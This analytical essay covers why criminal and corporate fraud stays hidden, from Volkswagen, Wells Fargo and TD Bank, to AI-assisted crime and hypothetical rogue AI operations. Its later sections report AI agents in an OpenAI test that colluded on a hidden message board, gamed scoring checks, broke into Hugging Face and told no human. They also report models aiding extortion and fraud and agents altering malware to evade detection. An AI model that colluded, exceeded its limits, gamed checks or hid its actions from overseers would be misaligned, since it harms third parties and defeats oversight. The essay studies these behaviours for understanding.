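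Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where strict new limits on nitrogen oxides, a harmful part of exhaust gas, took full effect with the 2007 models. The company admitted in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the US Department of Justice that supervisors in engine development realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the limits and sell well. The supervisors had engineers write software to cheat the official test instead.

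American regulators tested cars on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. When the software recognised this pattern, the car cleaned its exhaust properly. On the road, it cleaned the exhaust much less and sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

About 585,000 cars sold in the United States between 2009 and 2015 had software of this kind. Once the engineers had written it, copying it into another car took almost no work and no new accomplice. In 2012 Volkswagen engineers suspected that some cars were breaking down because they stayed in test mode on the road. They added a check on the steering wheel, which does not turn during a test on rollers, and customers got the new version when they brought their cars in for maintenance. A company that used AI agents to write its software might need even fewer people to know about the cheating.

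Volkswagen's plea agreement gives no total for the people who knew of the fraud, but it describes six supervisors and various engineers and other employees. About 40 people deleted files when exposure was close, and Volkswagen dismissed, suspended or disciplined 17. Even if only ten people had known for nine years, a 2 per cent chance each year that any given one of them would inform would have given an 84 per cent chance of exposure. The true chance of a person informing was probably much lower. Some engineers objected in 2006, but only to their bosses. One supervisor listened, told them to carry on and warned them not to get caught. The engineers had good jobs to lose and no prison sentence to shorten by going to the authorities.

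Even a secret that few people know is hard to keep if the evidence is in a product anyone can buy. Volkswagen's emissions fraud began to come out when researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on the road. Two of them, both Volkswagens, had emissions up to about 40 times the limit. Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. For more than a year, the company's staff gave regulators false explanations, until the regulators threatened not to approve the 2016 models. In August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials that the cars cleaned their exhaust differently during tests.

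Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. It had already agreed to spend about $11 billion on compensating car owners and reducing pollution.

### Wells Fargo: thousands of insiders

The American bank Wells Fargo told investors that it grew by selling more products to existing customers, and published the average number of products per household as proof. According to the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the bank, the head of its retail business approved the sales targets, and by about 2010 many managers thought they were far too high to meet honestly. Branch employees who missed the targets feared losing their jobs.

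Some employees forged customers' signatures to open accounts, then moved the customers' money into them so that the accounts would count as sales. Others changed customers' phone numbers or email addresses so that the customers would not hear about new accounts. Between 2002 and 2016 the bank opened millions of fraudulent or unauthorised accounts and other products.

Employees in different branches did similar things because they faced similar targets, so no central group had to plan the wrongdoing or keep it secret. Someone who forged a signature needed no help from another city and could expose little outside their own branch. The branches therefore worked rather like the cells of a heroin business, although nobody had designed them that way.

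Thousands of people were involved, and many did talk. In 2002 the bank dismissed a group of employees at a Colorado branch for faking sales, and in 2004 an internal investigations manager called the problem a "growing plague". From 2011 to 2016 the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300. The leaders of the retail business received these warnings but kept the targets high. They gave the board the impression that dishonest individuals were to blame, and dismissing employees one by one fitted that explanation. Nearly all of those who left worked in branches. As at the FBI laboratory, employees who complained could not expose much while the people they told preferred not to act.

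The scale became public in September 2016, when Wells Fargo settled with two federal regulators and the City of Los Angeles. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to end the criminal investigation and two related civil cases. Prosecutors promised not to charge the bank if it kept to the agreement for three years.

### TD Bank: a bank that did not look

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, helped other people's criminal businesses grow. Banks must watch for and report suspicious payments. According to the US Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* about the bank, TD Bank hardly updated its monitoring system between 2014 and 2022, and the system covered only about 8 per cent of transaction volume. Between January 2018 and April 2024, $18.3 trillion in transactions went unmonitored. Most of this was presumably lawful, but three laundering networks moved more than $670 million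 through the bank.

One launderer, Da Ying Sze, put more than $470 million through TD Bank and sometimes deposited over $1 million in cash in a day. He bribed employees with gift cards worth more than $57,000. That is about 12 cents for every $1,000 he laundered, a tiny fraction of the fees launderers usually charge. Another network paid five branch employees to open accounts and supply dozens of cash cards, which it used to move about $39 million to Colombia.

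Different people knew about different parts of the wrongdoing. Senior executives knew the monitoring was poor but wanted to keep each department's budget the same from year to year. The five employees knew they were taking money to help a suspicious customer. Neither group needed to know what the other was doing, and most of the bank's staff knew about neither the poor monitoring nor the payments.

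The police found out more about the laundering than TD Bank did. A third network, which posed as a jewellery business, moved nearly $120 million in 13 months before the authorities alerted the bank. The bank did not identify the role of the five employees until police arrested one of them in October 2023. A year later it pleaded guilty, and several agencies imposed penalties totalling about $3 billion, according to ICIJ's *TD Bank hit with $3B penalty in U.S. money laundering settlement* (2024).

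### How much corporate fraud stays hidden?

All three companies got caught, so they reveal little about how often others escape. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated the share of fraud that goes undetected by studying former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large American companies used Andersen in 2001, when a scandal destroyed one of them, the energy company Enron. Andersen collapsed too, and its other clients had to hire new auditors, who were afraid of missing another fraud like Enron's. Journalists and investors also began to look at these companies more closely.

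This was a natural experiment, an event that happens to treat similar groups differently. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that came to light by the end of 2003 and had begun before December 2001, so the companies could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny when they started it.

Their results imply that about 14 per cent of the former Andersen clients had to correct misleading accounts, compared with about 5 per cent of the other companies. If the two groups were equally dishonest, and the extra scrutiny of the Andersen clients uncovered every case, then ordinary scrutiny uncovers about 5 cases in every 14, or roughly a third. Combining these corrections with frauds that auditors had exposed gave a best estimate that 33 per cent of cases are uncovered, with a range of 24 to 45 per cent.

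Andersen's clients might have been more dishonest to begin with, but several measures of suspicious accounting from 1998 to 2000 show no sign of it. If the new auditors had only found fraud sooner, former Andersen clients should have had fewer discoveries than other companies between 2004 and 2006, but the two groups looked much alike again. The assumption that the new auditors caught all the fraud is harder to accept, because even nervous auditors must have missed some. That would make the true share of fraud that comes to light even lower than a third. But some new auditors may have demanded corrections that a calmer auditor would have thought unnecessary, which would make the share higher.

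The sample of frauds exposed by auditors is also small. There were 21, of which about seven must have been at former Andersen clients. If only five had been, the estimate from these cases alone would have risen from 29 to 41 per cent. The corrected accounts give a firmer result because there were 168 of them.

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large public companies were committing securities fraud (misleading investors about something important) that was later discovered. If only a third of such fraud is discovered, the true figure is about 10 per cent, which is the estimate Dyck and colleagues prefer. But the Andersen comparison for securities fraud alone suggests that 47 per cent is discovered, which would make the true figure about 7 per cent. By the same method, 41 per cent of companies misreport their accounts in an average year, even excluding clerical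 errors.

These frauds are only alleged, because the companies settled before any court decided whether they had meant to deceive. The estimate is also twenty years old, but it still gives good reason to think that most corporate fraud goes undetected.

It is less clear whether larger companies are more likely to get caught. Among companies with less than $750 million in assets, only about 29 per cent of securities fraud seems to lead to a lawsuit, probably because lawyers prefer to sue companies that can pay. But smaller companies seem slightly more likely than large ones to have to correct their accounts. This evidence only partly supports Reuter's expectation that larger enterprises are more likely to be exposed.

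### Who exposes it?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all the reported frauds in large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Most were exposed by someone other than the auditors, investors and federal securities regulator who might be expected to find them. According to a draft of the study, employees exposed 19 per cent of the cases, industry regulators 16 per cent and the media 14 per cent. People and agencies with a formal duty to find fraud made only 35 per cent of the discoveries before a 2002 law tightened the rules on company accounts, and slightly more than half afterwards.

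Employees have the best information about wrongdoing but often gain little by reporting it. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, and Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards affected who came forward without leading to more frivolous lawsuits. Volkswagen's engineers might have behaved differently if one of them could have expected a share of several billion dollars.

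Auditors are also a weaker limit than they may seem, because they mainly check accounts. An auditor could have confirmed Volkswagen's car sales without learning anything about the cars' exhaust emissions.

### What exposure costs a company

A ransomware group can drop its name after a scandal, but a legal company has a fixed identity and factories or branches that creditors can find. The settlements with Wells Fargo and TD Bank require any buyer of the business to take on its obligations, and they make a sale void if the contract omits this requirement.

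A legal company also has to keep records, and it has a strong reason to hand them over. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) with TD Bank describes how the bank reviewed hundreds of hours of its own surveillance video and gave prosecutors information about the individuals involved. The bank received a 20 per cent discount on its fine for cooperating against its own staff, much as a price-fixer can reduce its penalty by confessing first.

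Customers, lenders and investors can punish a company too. Dyck and colleagues use an earlier estimate that a company loses 25 per cent of its share value on average when its fraud is revealed. That loss probably reflects expected losses of customers and higher interest payments, as well as any fines. Wells Fargo's market value fell by about $7.8 billion in three drops after its 2016 settlements.

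Such losses can destroy a firm whose business depends almost entirely on trust. Arthur Andersen had collapsed long before the Supreme Court unanimously overturned its conviction for obstructing justice. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and TD Bank all survived their scandals. Drivers still want cars after a scandal, and switching banks is inconvenient.

### Are settlements just a cost of doing business?

Many critics argue that large companies treat penalties as a business cost, and TD Bank's history supports this view. In 2013 regulators fined the bank $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million in suspicious activity on time. Its monitoring stayed poor for another decade. In the later case, prosecutors gave the bank its discount even though it had not reported itself and had failed to tell them about a large gap in its monitoring. They also considered the harm that a harsher penalty might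 do to employees, investors and customers, most of whom had done nothing wrong. Most people's ignorance of an offence lets it grow inside a large company, and it also gives prosecutors a reason to be lenient.

Volkswagen's $2.8 billion fine also looks lenient beside the $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion suggested by federal sentencing guidelines, but most of the difference from the lower figure was money that Volkswagen had to pay to somebody else. Prosecutors started with an estimate of the loss, which they halved to $8.5 billion because a trial would have been risky for both sides. The guidelines multiplied this by two to four to get the range. Prosecutors then took about 20 per cent off the lower figure for cooperation and subtracted the $11 billion that Volkswagen was already spending on owners and pollution, which left a little under $2.8 billion.

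The fine, the civil penalties and the $11 billion came to about $26,000 for each car. Even if Volkswagen's managers had expected only a one-in-three chance of getting caught, the expected cost would have been about $8,700 a car, probably more than the company earned on a typical Jetta, so it is hard to see this as a reasonable business expense. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* also announced charges against six executives and employees, who would have to serve any prison sentences themselves.

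Some penalties restrict growth directly. TD Bank had to accept limits on expansion and a cap on its assets, according to White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea* (2024). A cap costs a bank more the longer it lasts and the faster its rivals grow, so it is harder to budget for than a fine.

Delay weakens all these penalties. Suppose a fraud brings in $1 billion now and carries a one-in-three chance of a $3 billion fine ten years later. The expected fine is $1 billion, the same as the gain. But if money invested today earns 8 per cent a year, the company needs to set aside only about $460 million to cover it. The fine would have to exceed about $6.5 billion to make the fraud unprofitable on average.

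The people who decide to break the law may also lose much less than the company. Suppose a manager owns $10 million of shares in a $10 billion company, and a fraud would add $2 million to the manager's bonuses. If exposure cuts the share price by a quarter, the manager loses $2.5 million. With a one-in-three chance of exposure, the manager's expected loss is about $830,000, which is less than the extra bonuses. The shareholders' combined expected loss is about $830 million. At Wells Fargo, some executives' pay depended partly on growth in products per household.

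Penalties on companies seem large enough to make many frauds unprofitable for shareholders, but they often don't affect the people who made the decision. The Volkswagen supervisor who approved the cheating software in November 2006 left that job in April 2007, before the company had sold any cars with the software in the United States.

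## Does AI let a small criminal group do the work of a large one?

Volkswagen could cheat on 585,000 cars with few insiders because software did the cheating. Other criminals similarly need fewer accomplices if AI writes and translates their messages and searches stolen files. It is harder to predict whether criminal groups will then shrink, grow or multiply, even if humans stay in charge and use AI only as a tool.

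### Fewer accomplices or more competitors?

Suppose AI lets each member of a ten-person group do the work of five people, so the group can do the work of 50. At the 2 per cent risk per member assumed earlier, its yearly chance of exposure stays at 18 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for a group of 50. The group could also do its old work with two people and cut the chance to 4 per cent. But AI also gives the boss a reason to hire. If each member used to bring in $50,000 a year and now brings in $250,000, an eleventh member would bring in five times as much as before for the same added risk.

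AI can also make it easier to deal with outsiders, as the telephone did in Coase's example. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that cybercriminals mostly trade with people who share their language, and that better translation could open up these markets. A group that can easily buy a service abroad has less reason to employ someone to provide it.

Hughes and colleagues describe two extremes. In the first, one person buys a "crime-gang-in-a-box", a set of AI agents that does work now split among several specialist businesses. In the second, which they call "vibercrime", AI coding assistants bring in more beginners and let new businesses start with fewer staff, but criminals keep trading much as before. Groups could stay small in both cases, though each group would do far more in the first.

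Higher output does not necessarily bring higher income. If every fraudster sends ten times as many messages to the same people, those people still have the same amount of money to lose.

### One person and 17 victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the best-known case of AI replacing a team. In about a month, a single criminal used the company's AI model, Claude, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal then threatened to publish the data. Claude did much of the work of breaking in, selected the files to take and used the victims' financial records to set the ransoms, which ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

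OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Klein's description is slightly stronger than the written account, in which the criminal gave Claude standing instructions and a list of preferred techniques. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed technical details to its partners. It gave no figure for ransoms paid, but if 29 per cent of the victims had paid, the same share as among ransomware victims in 2025, and each had paid only $75,000, the criminal would have made about $370,000 in a month.

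Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more cases, from December 2025 to August 2026. A French-speaking activist working alone attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. AI agents did much of the searching and programming. The activist published a database that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement. Anthropic says it disrupted the campaign but does not mention an arrest.

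Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then collected login credentials for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted the authorities and victims. Anthropic doesn't say how many people were involved, but the affiliates seemed to use their own tools and methods, so they look more like several small businesses than one large one.

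Anthropic describes these cases as its most notable rather than as typical, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Even so, the cases are good evidence that one person can now do work that used to require several, although people usually still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money.

### Who types the messages in a romance scam?

Fraud compounds have far more workers than most hacking groups, so AI could save them more labour. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance scams in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent spent their time finding victims and winning their trust by text message. The other 13 per cent took the victims' money, laundered it, and ran the division and its computers.

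If AI took over all the messaging, about 39 people could do the work of 300. The division might need even fewer, since some of the managers supervise the people who type. It would also no longer hold captives who might inform on it. And it would need much less of the housing that makes a compound easy to find and raid.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could do this job. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI system. They trusted the AI more, and 46 per cent (about ten people) did what it asked, compared with 18 per cent (about four) for the human. The sample was small, and agreeing to a request in an experiment is much easier than handing over savings. But the result suggests that AI can keep up a friendly conversation for days without being recognised as AI.

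Anthropic found that a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps had automated most of its conversations with users, while promising them that everyone they met was human. In two weeks of April 2026, the studio used over 4,700 invented profiles to exchange messages with at least 25,000 users, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. If a worker can type 500 messages a day, sending that many by hand in the same time would take nearly 340 workers. But the studio still hired real people part-time for live video calls, and showed users about one real person for every three invented profiles. If that ratio held across all the apps, the studio had well over a thousand part-time workers. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI developers, but gives no total for the users' losses.

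Other fraudsters have added AI to a human workforce. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based in the Cambodian town of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to victims. It also used ChatGPT to advertise "chatter" jobs and keep records of employees' debts and fines. OpenAI does not say how many people worked for the network or what share of the work AI did. The network may have contacted hundreds of targets before OpenAI banned its accounts and informed the authorities.

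OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a partly automated operation, a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Its operators wrote some of their requests to ChatGPT by hand and left other conversations to an automated chatbot. One reason automation is slow may be that captive workers cost little, so replacing them saves less than replacing well-paid staff would.

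In 2025 Europol forecast that fully autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks run entirely by AI. In each of these cases, people still ran the business and collected the money, so none of them fits that forecast.

### How much money do people lose to AI fraud?

In its 2025 figures, the FBI counted crimes involving AI separately for the first time. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* reports 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI. The $893 million in losses was about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from all internet crime. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion, or 26 per cent, in a year. Even if all the AI-linked losses were new, they would account for only about a fifth of the rise.

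The average complaint that mentioned AI involved about $40,000, compared with $21,000 for all complaints. The difference may reflect the type of scam rather than AI making fraudsters more successful. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment scams caused $632 million of the AI-linked losses, and such scams tend to cause large losses with or without AI.

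The FBI's figure may be too low, because victims often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote to them. It may also include complaints that mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a fake AI product. Losses do not show how many people committed the crimes. The number of ransomware groups has risen, which is consistent with AI helping small groups multiply, but cheap access and leaked software could also explain the increase.

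### What criminals tell each other about AI

Criminals' own forums suggest that AI has changed much less than the developers' reports imply. Hughes and colleagues studied a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages and found that, up to January 2026, AI saved time for people who could already program but gave beginners little that ready-made attack tools did not. They found no market for AI services that would run a criminal business's servers or launder its takings. AI had more effect on trades that had long been automated, such as social media bots, websites filled with cheap text to earn advertising money, and some romance scams.

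Since January, many forum members have started using Claude for ordinary programming. They often announce a finished product, then complain that they cannot make money from it. Some people who sell fake online relationships say customers have become suspicious of automated chat, and one advised a seller working with a real woman to advertise that fact and charge more. If this suspicion is common, automation may lower the income from each conversation and make human labour more valuable again.

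Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, found a similar pattern in nearly 68,000 posts on Dread, a darknet forum. Members often discussed AI when learning skills and sharing techniques, but hardly ever when discussing attacks on banks or money laundering. About 72 per cent of users posted about only one of six stages of fraud, so AI has not obviously turned specialists into generalists. But that figure covers posts going back to 2018, so it cannot show whether specialisation has recently declined.

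The forums have their own bias, because people who have found a profitable use for AI have a reason to keep quiet. Professional fraud businesses may not discuss their work there. Most of the evidence also stops in January 2026, before many of Anthropic's later cases. A few capable people have probably gained a great deal from AI, while most forum members have gained little.

### Can rented AI inform on its user?

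Most of the criminals in the developers' reports used hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. The provider can set the model to refuse harmful requests, look for suspicious use, ban accounts and report users to the police. The provider is often a better informant than an accomplice would be, because it does not share in the profits or need leniency, and it may have a written record of everything the user asked for.

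If a provider has a 5 per cent chance each month of noticing a criminal user, it has a 46 per cent chance of doing so over a year, compared with the 18 per cent chance that one of ten human accomplices would talk. A criminal who replaces all ten with rented AI could therefore face a higher risk of exposure.

However, the usual result is a ban, which is much less serious than an arrest. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About two-thirds of them used AI to write malware or other attack tools. A banned user can often open another account. After Anthropic shut out a service that resold access to Claude, the service's operator was back within days.

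A provider may also blame the wrong person or see only part of the crime. The French-speaking activist used access stolen from legitimate customers, so the attacks seemed to come from those customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some offenders use different models for different parts of their work, much as a heroin wholesaler divides staff into cells. Companies can make up for this by sharing information. For example, OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp.

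Refusals hinder some criminals more than others. Hughes and colleagues report that by late 2024 forum members were frustrated because tricks for getting around the safeguards often stopped working within a week. But a romance scammer's requests can look like harmless conversation. Gressel and colleagues tested three popular safety filters on romance-scam dialogues, and the filters detected none of them. A provider probably has to compare many conversations and accounts to recognise this kind of fraud.

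Defenders use AI for such comparisons. After the 17 thefts, Anthropic began building an automated system to recognise similar activity. Attackers can also use AI to avoid detection. In Anthropic's 2026 report, a Russian espionage group used AI agents to do the work that Conti's software testers had done. The agents checked whether security programs could detect the group's malware and altered it until it was no longer detected.

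### What changes with open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see their requests or ban them. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to design a telephone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Banning the consultant ended the use of Claude in the design work, but the finished system used local models and could keep running without Claude.

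A criminal who uses an open-weight model may have to accept worse results in return for secrecy. Forum members said such models were slower and much less useful than hosted ones, and needed expensive equipment. This disadvantage should shrink as open-weight models improve. To repeat the 17 thefts, a criminal would need a model only about as good as the Claude of mid-2025, and developers of open-weight models have had more than a year to catch up. Developers also cannot add new safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

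Running a model privately creates work, since somebody has to set up and maintain the computers. Cybercrime businesses were already short of people willing to do that, although some forum members have begun to give dull maintenance jobs to AI agents.

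## Which limits disappear when the accomplices are AI copies?

Criminals who use AI as a tool still rely on a few people, who can demand pay, quit or talk to the police. A rogue AI operation, meaning one or more unconstrained AI agents that no human controls, could start copies of its own software instead of recruiting people. Copying would remove some of the limits that keep human criminal groups small, but others would return in a different form.

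### Pay, recruitment, training and supervision

The warehouse worker in the earlier example wanted an extra $15,000 a year for the risk of prison, and fifty workers who feared each other wanted $1,225,000 in total. An AI copy has no legal job to give up and can't go to prison, so the operation pays for computing instead of wages and compensation for risk.

Copying also removes most of the difficulty of recruiting. A neighbourhood gang may have to raise everyone's pay to attract a 21st member, but a 21st copy needn't cost more than the 20th. A copy made from the operation's own files can't be an undercover officer, but if the operation works with agents it did not start, an investigator could be running one of them.

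A new copy needs little training because it starts with the original's skills. But the other copies won't know what it learns on the job unless it leaves them notes, and investigators can find those notes, just as they can find an illegal business's account books.

Copies also need less supervision, because they don't leave work early or steal to cover living expenses. They can still misunderstand instructions or undo each other's work. They are also likely to miss the same errors, so an agent that asks a copy to check a bad plan may not learn what is wrong with it.

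It is harder to predict whether copies would trust each other. Copies that want the same result have little reason to cheat each other, but copies running the same software can have different aims, as when two of them bid against each other for different clients at an auction. Even copies with the same aim need to check whether a message really came from another copy, and this check partly replaces judging an accomplice's character.

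### Two hundred people and 200 copies

If 200 people each have an independent 2 per cent chance of informing in a given year, the exposure formula gives a 98 per cent chance that at least one does. If 200 AI copies each have the same 2 per cent chance but always decide alike, the chance that any of them informs is also 2 per cent. Both groups average four informants a year, but in the human group a few people inform almost every year, while the copies all inform together about once in 50 years.

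A little independence among the copies removes much of this advantage. If they all make the same decision in nine years out of ten and decide independently in the tenth, their average chance of exposure rises to about 12 per cent a year.

Copies of the same model have the same tendency to inform in the same situation, but copies of today's models don't always decide alike, because models choose their words partly at random and each copy may see different information. *Why did my model do that?* describes a test in which the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors in a company involved in surveillance. Sometimes it added its concerns to the email, sometimes it refused, and sometimes it did as it was told. It raised the alarm in 65 per cent of runs, or 35 per cent after the researchers removed ethically related content. At 35 per cent, three copies deciding independently would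 have a 73 per cent chance of producing at least one informant. A large group of copies is safe from informants only if each copy's chance of informing is extremely small or their decisions are closely linked.

Linked decisions would also make leniency for informers less effective. Suppose two accomplices each lose 1 if both stay silent and 5 if both inform. If only one informs, the informer loses nothing and the other loses 10. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does. But two copies that are certain to decide alike can only lose 1 each or 5 each, so they do better when both stay silent. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives either copy a good reason to stay silent.

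Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, propose leniency for AI agents that report a conspiracy. The first agent to report would escape penalties and keep its rewards, and later ones would get less leniency. Idowu et al. acknowledge that penalties may not work well when a developer can replace a punished agent with a slightly altered version. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes that robots working in a shared system pay a deposit, which they lose if a fellow conspirator reports them with valid evidence. Both schemes need a manager who controls the agents' rewards or deposits, and a rogue AI operation would have no such manager.

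Investigators who capture one copy can also run it thousands of times, learn its habits and look for the same habits elsewhere. If they have a 0.5 per cent chance a year of catching any particular copy, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 200 within a year, and if that copy has a trait that identifies the rest, the whole operation is exposed. With the same chance of capture, 200 people in cells of five would lose about five members a year on average, assuming each person caught exposed only their own cell. The operation could alter its copies so that they had no trait in common, but the altered copies might then differ in whether they would inform on the others.

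### How OpenAI's agents worked together

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on one unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most were copies of each other.

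Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. They had found a way to produce the answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check their methods. Most joined the attack to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's scoring program had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours of the first message. The next morning, its founder passed its notes to an agent that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. That agent became the main organiser of the wider effort to cheat, and while active it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Other agents divided up the work they received and passed parts of it on. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that began with the organiser. During the attack, several coordinators assigned agents to specialise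 in different parts of it.

The investigators noticed no free-riding and only a few explicit exchanges of favours. Agents often took on jobs that others assigned them, as in a firm, although nobody had hired them and they could ignore the instructions.

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks to get information for the others. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little computing budget left. One reluctant agent agreed after another told it that it had already lost its chance of a good score and that its experiment could help hundreds. Another volunteer's run ended during an experiment, and the others warned against repeating it.

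Many volunteers thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose and may not have been acting out of altruism. The agent that first suggested one kind of experiment cancelled its own version when the risk to its task seemed too high.

The cooperation often broke down. Agents overwrote shared files and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began adding digital signatures to their messages. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

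### Did any agent refuse or tell a human?

Of the 533 agents already using the board, over 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. Many had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some had questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes others that left the group, and reports that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

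Agents could also restrain each other. One asked on the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). But group pressure could also overcome an agent's doubts. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

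No agent told a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting, about 24 would have reported. None did, which suggests that the chance was much lower in this setting. But if copies tend to decide alike, the silence of 1,200 copies is much weaker evidence than the silence of 1,200 people would be.

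OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using an earlier message board but decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, staff rebuilt the affected system and accidentally wiped the board. The agents found another way to communicate within two days, as Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes.

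Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI systems and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI investigated a new alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the attack the next day, partly because it found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. By then, about a week had passed since the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

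### Why the test setting matters

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. In its later experiment, the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The tasks also encouraged cheating. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some agents also had enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

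OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in some other settings, which may explain why they cooperated so readily. Copies of a model without that training might behave differently. Most of the agents in the tests never used the board.

The incident is also a poor test of loyalty. Nobody offered the agents a reward for informing on each other, and they didn't have to divide profits. They only had to work together for the few days of the attack, rather than keep a business running for years. The incident does show that copies can organise themselves quickly.

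However, nobody had designed these agents to form a criminal group. Someone who set out to build one could choose a more obedient model and give it better coordination tools, so a deliberate operation might work more smoothly.

### Models that report wrongdoing

Some models have reported wrongdoing without being told to. In tests before its 2025 release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted regulators, the police or the media about suspected crimes, according to Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*. The companies and evidence were fake, and the model had more freedom to act than its standard version.

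*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested several models with staged misconduct and found that how often they reported it varied widely between model families. Telling a model to act morally made reporting much more common. More complex tasks made it less common, as did giving the model more tools and clearer alternatives to reporting. The OpenAI agents had long, difficult tasks, so their silence fits this pattern.

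*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), by contrast, describes tests in which leading models helped with fraud. A criminal who wants AI accomplices therefore has to know how a particular model behaves, and testing it in one situation may not reliably show how it will behave in another.

Developers have reasons to discourage models from reporting crimes. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* quotes Anthropic's warning that such reporting could misfire if the model sees incomplete or misleading information. Suppose a model examines 100,000 business deals, ten of which are criminal. If it reports 90 per cent of the criminal deals and 0.1 per cent of the honest ones, it makes nine correct reports and about 100 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of its reports are correct.

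*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that developers could train models to investigate further and match their reports to the evidence. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that the law should protect whistleblowing by artificial agents and perhaps require it. It would be dangerous for criminals to copy a model that reliably reports crimes, because each copy could inform on them.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

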